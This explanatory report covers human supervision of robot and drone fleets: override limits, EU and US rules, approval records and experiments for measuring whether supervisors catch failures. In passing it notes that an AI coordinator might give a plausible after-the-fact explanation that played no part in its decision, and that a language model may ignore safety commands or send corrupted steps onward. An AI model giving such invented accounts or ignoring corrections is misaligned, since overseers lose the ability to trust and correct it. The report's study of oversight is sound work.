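One reasonable approach is to let the supervisor override some limits but not others. For example, nobody on shift could override the limit on how much force a robot may use near a person's body. The supervisor could override a rule that carts must stay 2 metres from people, but only for one cart, at walking pace, while she holds down a button and watches the camera. She would then answer for that movement. If she has no way to override a limit, the person who set it should answer for the consequences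 when it stops a robot from acting.

The third conflict arises when an order reaches only some of the robots. The supervisor makes aisle 6 one-way, and five of the six carts confirm. Cart 3 has lost its connection and may still enter from the wrong end. Each cart can obey a restriction, such as an aisle closure, as soon as it receives the order. But a new permission, such as driving faster in aisle 6 because it is now one-way, should take effect only after every cart has confirmed.

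Waiting for cart 3 could take all day, so each cart's permission to enter the aisle should expire after a set time, such as 30 seconds, unless the server renews it. A disconnected cart must then stop at the entrance when its permission runs out. The server waits for the permission to expire, plus a few seconds to allow for clock errors and for any cart already inside to leave, and can then release the other five. The supervisor's screen should read "five of six confirmed", not "order sent", because she can't fairly be held responsible for a cart if she was led to believe it had followed the order.

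### European rules

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect malfunctions, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

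These duties were to begin in August 2026 for a list of sensitive uses and in August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not limit how many machines one person may oversee, or settle whether eight robots under one coordinator are one system or several. It requires two people to agree only for some remote biometric identification. However, oversight must suit the risks, the degree of autonomy and the context, so an organisation would find it hard to justify giving a supervisor more robots than they can watch.

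The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, fits the warehouse more closely. It defines the supervisor as the person responsible for supervising autonomous mobile machinery, and the supervisory function as remote surveillance that need not be continuous. The function must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and alert her to present or impending danger. It may allow her only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. These actions must be possible only when she can see the area, directly or by camera, and the protective devices are working. The machine must not operate autonomously while the function is inactive.

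This regulation therefore largely prevents a person from overruling a safety device. Read strictly, it would also stop a supervisor from using the supervisory function to send a cart down another aisle, so that order would presumably have to go through the planning software as a new job.

The regulation's text describes supervision of a single machine. When three carts stop together, the supervisor must look at each one before restarting it, which adds to the queue. The regulation does address groups in one respect. When machines work together, the stop controls must also halt any machine that would be dangerous if it continued. This supports treating the humanoids with the shelf as one machine.

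European compensation law also limits how much a supervisor's approval can shift liability away from the manufacturer. Under the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, an injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product, including software, without proving fault. The manufacturer's liability to that person isn't reduced when someone else's mistake contributed to the harm.

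### One pilot and several drones

US rules for small drones come closest to the view that one named person must have the final say. Under eCFR's *Part 107* (2016), the official text of the rules for drones under 55 pounds, every flight has a remote pilot in command who "is directly responsible for and is the final authority as to" its operation. The pilot must be able to direct the drone and must ensure that it will pose no undue hazard if control is lost for any reason. An uncertified person may work the controls only if the pilot can take over immediately.

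The same rules forbid anyone to act as pilot for more than one drone at a time. Rupprecht Law quotes guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that automation does not change this. The FAA can waive the ban for an applicant who shows that the operation would be safe, and can attach conditions. According to eCFR, the rules it can waive include the one-drone limit but not the pilot's final authority. A pilot with a waiver to fly four drones is therefore just as responsible for each as a pilot flying only one.

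The FAA has begun to grant such waivers more widely. *The BVLOS revolution continues*, which the drones' manufacturer, Skydio, paid to publish, reports that in September 2025 the FAA allowed a single pilot at the Las Vegas police to oversee up to four drones. It also reports that the FAA approved twelve more public safety agencies after setting up a simpler process. DroneXL (2026) covered the approvals in March. Design Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver* reports that one pilot may oversee six security drones, but this claim also comes from the company that received the waiver.

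Applicants for these waivers have to explain how the pilot's workload stays manageable, so the FAA does consider, case by case, whether one person can supervise several drones. Skydio's software addresses this by letting the pilot pause, lower or send home all the drones with one click, or take manual control of any one. Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* reports that the agency remains reluctant to grant any waiver that increases risk, even to protect police officers.

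The proposed Part 108 rule would replace many individual waivers for drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* lists package delivery, farming, surveying and public safety among the uses. Instead of a pilot in command, each operator would have an operations supervisor responsible for the whole operation and flight coordinators who oversee the flights. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate (Holland & Knight, 2025). Much of the responsibility would move from an individual pilot to a company.

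The FAA's proposed rule would in some cases let one supervisor oversee a whole fleet of highly automated drones, according to Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*, which finds the proposal's distinctions inconsistent in places. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the simpler of two kinds of approval would allow a company about 100 drones for deliveries or 25 for surveying. These limits apply to a company's fleet and don't establish how many drones one person can handle. A company with one coordinator for 100 drones would be in a very different position from one with 20 coordinators.

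Part 108 is not yet law. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the White House has been reviewing the final version since 10 July 2026 and that the FAA has until 7 December to issue it. In FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*, a senior transport official says the delay is partly due to concern about locking the industry into one technology, and indicates that the final rule will closely follow the published proposal.

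### Cars without drivers

Rules for driverless cars vary more. Germany's Road Traffic Act requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres that the car proposes. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must refuse it and put itself in a state of minimal risk. The Act does not specify how many cars one supervisor may oversee.

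The EU's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles allow a "remote intervention operator" to help a car but not to drive it. The car's software controls the driving throughout, much as in Waymo's arrangement.

From July 2026, California law requires a company that receives an emergency message about an area to direct its whole fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes. This makes the company, not one remote worker, responsible for the response. The requirement would not by itself clear cars that have lost their connection, which was a possible problem in the San Francisco power cut.

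### Armed drones

With armed drones, the final say may be a decision to kill. The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Operators must be trained, and weapons must have controls they can readily understand and clear ways to activate and deactivate them. Senior officials must also review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive does not require a person to approve every target, nor does it limit how many drones one person may command. For a group of drones, human judgement might therefore consist of choosing the area, time and kinds of target in advance.

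More than ten years of UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons have produced voluntary principles but no treaty. A group of experts, whose mandate runs to a review conference in November 2026, has been working on possible elements of an agreement, including human judgement and control suited to the context. States still disagree about whether to adopt binding rules. A general duty of human control would not settle how that duty applies to one commander with a hundred drones.

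### What an approval record must contain

These rules help little after an accident if nobody can reconstruct who decided what. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and their users to keep the logs for at least six months. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to record data about decisions by safety software and keep that data for a year. Under Part 107, a remote pilot must report a serious injury to the FAA within ten days. Records that meet these requirements could still omit the information the supervisor had when she approved a plan.

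For the two carts, a useful approval record would contain:

1. The supervisor's name and role, which robots she held at the time, and any handover during the plan.
2. The exact version of the plan, and how far her approval extended. If it covered one crossing, the coordinator could not reuse it for the next.
3. The limits and corrections in force, such as her instruction about the wet floor, and the versions of the software and models.
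4. What was on her screen, including warnings, alternatives, the reasons given and the age of each robot's position report.
5. When the plan appeared, when she answered, how many other requests were waiting, and whether she approved, edited or simply let a veto period run out.
6. Which robots received the order and confirmed it, what the safety filters changed, and every later change to the plan.

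The fifth item helps show whether the supervisor considered a plan before approving it. If a plan for eight robots takes 20 seconds to read and the supervisor approved it in two, the record shows that they could not have read it all. If forty requests were waiting, the record also reflects the manager's decision about staffing. Without that context, a company could use the log to blame the person whose name appears on it.

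The record of an incident should come from logged events. In GURU, reviewers audit the data passed between components and the rules engine's decisions, rather than a language model's account of what it did. If engineers ask a coordinator after the collision why it left four seconds between the carts, it might generate a sensible explanation that had no part in the calculation. The log should therefore preserve the inputs, so that engineers can rerun the plan without the wet-floor instruction.

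## How to test whether supervision works

An approval log records what a supervisor did, but not the failures she never noticed. People disagree about what would show that her supervision works. Many studies report how often the robots finished the job or how rarely a person had to step in. Gaube and colleagues set a stricter test, which counts oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. To meet it, the supervisor has to take over when a robot gives up, detect errors the robot hasn't reported, and leave it alone when it is working well.

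When robots are capable, task success mostly measures the robots' performance. It is still a reasonable measure of supervision, since the fleet exists to finish jobs and anything useful the supervisor does should eventually raise the success rate. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), an operator finished tightening bolts by remote control after a robot's bolt driver had failed, and 95% of the 20 trials succeeded. In the only failure, the robot collided with itself and the operator remained unaware of it, though one failure is too few to judge the operator by.

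### Equal intervention rates, unequal supervisors

A low intervention rate can mean that the robots are capable or that nobody is paying attention. Suppose two warehouses, North and South, each complete 1,000 jobs in a month with 20 interventions.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 20 | 20 |
| Jobs in which a robot went wrong | 20 | 40 |
| Failures the supervisor caught and fixed | 18 | 10 |
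| Needless interventions | 2 | 10 |
| Missed failures | 2 | 30 |
| Share of failures caught | 90% | 25% |
| Jobs completed correctly | 99.8% | 97.0% |

South's 97% is less impressive when compared with what the robots would have done alone. If the needless interventions did no harm, South would have completed 96% of its jobs without a supervisor and North 98%.

The number of interventions $I$ mixes several things together:

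$$I = hF + f(N-F)$$

$N$ is the number of jobs, $F$ the number in which a robot goes wrong, $h$ the share of those that the supervisor catches, and $f$ the share of the other jobs that she interrupts. A manager who knows only $N$ and the number of interventions, $I$, can't work out $F$, $h$ or $f$. If South's interventions fall to ten next month, the robots may have improved or the supervisor may have stopped looking.

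The share of failures caught can mislead too, because a supervisor who stopped every robot would catch them all. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which a person has to tell real trouble from harmless events. Psychologists often measure this ability with

$$d' = z(h) - z(f)$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. North's supervisor scores about 4.2 and South's about 1.6. If South's manager tells the supervisor to step in more readily, she might catch 20 of the 40 failures instead of 10. But if her $d'$ stays the same, she will also interrupt about 49 healthy jobs instead of 10. She would catch twice as many failures without having become any better at recognising them.

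### What each measure can show

To calculate a detection rate, researchers need to know about the failures that nobody noticed. They can plant failures or review recordings afterwards. It also helps to know which failures software would have caught. *RoboMonitor* (2026) describes an automatic monitor that detected 15 of 18 failures while a real robot packed reels, and never triggered a recovery by mistake. Adding a person would raise that detection rate only if they caught some of the three failures the monitor missed, and catching just those three would raise it to 100%.

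Response time depends on when the clock starts. In *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026), a robot assigns each failure to one of two operators, and response time is measured from when the operator hears of the failure until somebody resolves it. That is a sensible way to compare methods of assigning work, but it leaves out any time the robot could have been in trouble before it told anyone. To test supervision, researchers should start the clock when the failure begins and measure separately how long it takes to notice the failure, decide what to do, take control and fix the problem. In the bolting trials, operators needed 3 to 10 seconds just to take manual control, during which a cart moving at 0.8 metres per second would travel 2.4 to 8 metres.

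An average response time leaves out the failures a person missed. A supervisor who catches five of ten failures, taking 10 seconds each, scores better than one who catches nine, taking 20 seconds each. A fairer measure is the share of all failures that each supervisor fixes before harm occurs.

The quality of a correction depends on what would have happened without it. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) tests this by replaying 40 situations a robot had been in, once with an intervention and once without, from closely matched starting conditions. If the robot frees itself in both runs, the person deserves no credit. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which tests AI supervisors of office software, also uses replay and penalizes the supervisor for both needless interventions and missed mistakes.

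Judging recovery takes longer than judging a single correction. A cart may leave one dead end and enter another, or get moving again by taking an aisle that two other carts had reserved. Researchers should therefore follow the whole fleet until it is back on plan.

To measure situation awareness directly, researchers can pause a simulation, hide the screen and ask the supervisor which robots have stopped, why they stopped and where a particular cart will be in a minute. They compare the answers with the simulator's record. The questions can change what the supervisor watches afterwards, and nobody can pause a real fleet in the middle of a lift. A correct answer also doesn't mean the supervisor would have acted on what they knew.

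NASA-TLX, a widely used questionnaire, asks people to rate the mental and physical demands of a task, the time pressure, their effort, their frustration and how well they did. A low workload score may mean that the tools are good or the person has overlooked many of the robots. Body sensors record continuously without interrupting anyone, but a faster heartbeat can come from thinking, stress or movement, which was a problem in the OFFSET test. These measures are more useful in combination. *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025) recorded victims found, reaction times and switches between levels of autonomy alongside NASA-TLX and ratings of trust. Researchers can then check whether the people who reported a low workload were also slow to react.

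Trust should match reliability for each robot, because an average can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the supervisor expects cart 1 to finish 90% of its jobs and cart 2 to finish 70%, but the true figures are the other way round. Her average expectation is exactly right, yet she will watch the wrong cart. With $t_i$ for her expectation of robot $i$ and $r_i$ for its actual reliability, the average mismatch is

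$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |t_i - r_i|$$

which is 0.2 for these two carts. What people report may also differ from how they behave. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment in which robot failures lowered people's reported trust without a corresponding change in how they spoke. Researchers should therefore also record which robots a supervisor checks and how often.

### People in the benchmarks

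Nguyen and colleagues' October 2026 survey assessed whether simulators, datasets and other test resources include humanoids, several agents, realistic networks, physical interaction between the agents, and people. No resource combines all five. Only two of the twelve entries in the comparison fully include people, and neither has a realistic network or physical interaction between robots. One of the two is the benchmark released with Fleet-DAgger, and Fleet-DAgger's main experiments used trained policies in place of human supervisors.

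The survey also found that studies of people mostly pair one person with one robot, and that how supervision workload grows with fleet size is largely unmeasured. Research on other robots fills only part of this gap. Crandall and Cummings tested teams of different sizes, up to eight simulated robots. The OFFSET team measured workload with many more vehicles, but the weather, the network and the mission changed along with the number of vehicles.

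Nguyen and colleagues recommend consistent reporting across studies instead of a single large benchmark. In studies that involve people, they want researchers to report how often people intervene, their situation awareness, and whether their trust matches the robots' reliability. This would be a clear improvement, but North and South would still report the same intervention frequency, so researchers also need to report missed failures.

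Recent benchmarks for embodied teams mainly measure how well the agents work with each other. *CoCoBench* (2026) compares 11 AI models on household tasks and finds that coordination is harder in larger teams. *MECoBench* (2026) studies how communication affects teams of up to five agents. *DeCoNav-Act* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares its benchmark with 12 earlier ones on five properties, none of which is whether a person is present. Its own 500 tasks begin with a written instruction, and the tests then measure whether the team succeeds, how efficiently it moves and whether objects pass from one robot to the next.

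Tests of supervision could borrow a technique from DeCoNav-Act. Robots often fail before they have to cooperate, so Wu and colleagues also start some trials from saved states just before a handoff. A reference program can perform the first robot's part, which shows whether the second would have coped with a good handoff. Researchers could start a supervisor's session from a saved state too, such as just after one robot has left a mug slightly out of its partner's reach, and see whether the supervisor notices. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents under changing tasks and execution failures, could supply other situations.

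When benchmarks include people, they often have them do something other than supervise. In *CoHuB*, people operate humanoids through virtual reality to collect training data. *HRIBench* (2026) observes that researchers usually judge a robot by whether it completes an action, with the person outside the loop. It adds a human partner whose behaviour is scripted. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) sends scripted commands to a language model that controls a humanoid and checks whether the model complies with safety rules. This tests an important half of supervision, because a correction is useless if the robot ignores it. It doesn't test the other half, whether a person would give the command in time, because the script always sends it on time.

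### Simulated supervisors, short trials and experts

Simulated supervisors let researchers run thousands of trials cheaply. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* simulates users who answer every alert immediately, so that differences in skill can be studied without differences in response time. It also includes a study with real novices. But simulated supervisors who answer immediately can't reproduce the six-minute queue that forms when ten robots call one person at once.

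A simulation can have realistic scenarios even if its simulated people don't behave like real ones. *HAS-Bench* (2026) simulates people working with AI agents, and human reviewers check whether a sample of its scenarios is realistic. But a simulated person in a realistic scenario may still never get bored or look at the wrong screen.

Researchers can improve a simulated supervisor by building it from records of real ones. *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall and Cummings, 2008) describes a search-and-rescue simulation with 64 people. A model built from data on one version of the system predicted reasonably well how the results would change with a different interface or more capable vehicles.

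People supervising eight vehicles in these studies also typically sent more into the maze in the first minute than they could manage. In the last minute they hurried to get vehicles out, often too late. A simulated supervisor has to misjudge its own capacity in the same way, which an idealised one would not do. It can learn this only from data in which people were overloaded.

Short laboratory trials have a statistical problem as well as the problem of vigilance. If a supervisor catches all $n$ planted failures, the highest miss rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is

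$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a supervisor catches all six failures in a test, the upper 95% confidence bound on her miss rate is still 39%. She would have to catch 60 out of 60 to bring it just below 5%. But 60 failures in an hour would keep almost anyone alert, so the result would be weak evidence of how she would perform in a warehouse with one serious silent error every eight shifts. It is better to test many people over long shifts, with a few failures each.

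Participants who know they are in a study of failures also watch more closely than they would at work. In the tunnel experiment by Jiang and colleagues, every mission contained one planted failure, so people could learn to expect it. The participants were staff and doctoral students at a research agency and a university, and the five experienced ones were all the experts the researchers could find. Experts like these, or like OFFSET's commanders, can show what is possible with a lot of practice, but an employer needs to know how the people it can hire will perform.

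### A sound experiment

An experiment comparing fleets of 10, 30 and 100 robots could settle the dispute over how many robots one person can supervise, and could also test whether people notice failures. Researchers would recruit 60 people who do similar work, such as warehouse dispatchers, and train them until they passed a test. Each participant would work six eight-hour shifts in a simulated warehouse. They would work two shifts with each fleet size, one with a communication delay of 0.2 seconds and the other with a delay of 2 seconds. Half of the participants would only respond to calls for help, while the other half would also check every robot on a schedule. The order of the shifts would vary between participants.

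Ordinary calls would increase with the number of robots, but the number of planted failures would not. Otherwise, the people with 100 robots would also get more practice at finding failures. The researchers would plant three kinds:

- A robot gets stuck and calls for help.
- A robot fails silently, for instance by driving smoothly to the wrong bay. Each shift would have zero, one or two of these, with an average of one, so that nobody could predict them.
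- A network fault stops a third of the fleet at once. In some shifts, another robot would fail silently while the supervisor was dealing with the queue.

*Physical Agentic AI* (2026) shows that planting faults is practical and informative. The researchers planted eight faults in missions for a simulated robot crew directed by a language model. When no software enforced the limits, the model sent out all eight faulty steps, and six made a robot move. If a coordinate was corrupted, the model might estimate a position from the surrounding text and send the rover anyway, and the rover would look healthy to a supervisor.

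The 360 shifts would contain about 360 silent failures, or 60 for each combination of fleet size and delay. If people caught half of those 60, the margin of error would be roughly 13 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to detect a large drop in performance but not a small one. The analysis would have to account for several results coming from the same person. Supervisors of reliable robots would see silent failures less often than once per shift, so people would probably do somewhat worse in real work than in the test.

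The simulator would run every shift twice more from the same starting state. In one run, the robots would have only their fallbacks and no supervisor. In the other, an automatic monitor would trigger prepared recoveries. The supervisor's contribution would be the difference in harm between these runs and the supervised run. The researchers should report injuries, damaged robots and late jobs separately, because in a combined score many punctual deliveries could offset an injury.

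The experiment could settle several disputes, at least for this kind of work. It would not settle who should have the final say, because that depends partly on what people can fairly be held responsible for.

| Disputed claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One person can supervise 100 robots | Harm per robot hardly rises between 10 and 100, even after the network fault | Harm per robot rises sharply with fleet size |
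| Calls for help make regular checks unnecessary | Both groups catch about the same share of silent failures | The group that makes checks catches clearly more and prevents more harm |
| People improve on good automatic monitoring | Supervised shifts have less harm than shifts with the monitor alone | Harm is the same, or needless interventions increase it |
| People stop noticing trouble during a long shift | They catch fewer silent failures in the last two hours than in the first two | They catch about the same share throughout |
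| Few interventions are a sign of good supervision | With the same robots, those who intervene least also miss the fewest failures | They miss as many as the others, or more |

The delay conditions would show at which fleet sizes a slow link matters. With 10 robots, a two-second delay might have little effect on someone who sets goals but a large effect on someone who has to steer. With 100, the queue might be so long that the delay no longer matters.

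The researchers should then repeat a smaller version with real machines. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* similarly moves from text commands to simulation to trials on a physical humanoid, to check that the model behaves the same way in each. In the warehouse, the planted failures would have to be harmless, such as an empty bin heading to the wrong bay. The supervisors would know that tests would happen but not when. An employer could continue with one or two tests a month, which would also show whether people's skills fade after a year in which almost nothing goes wrong.
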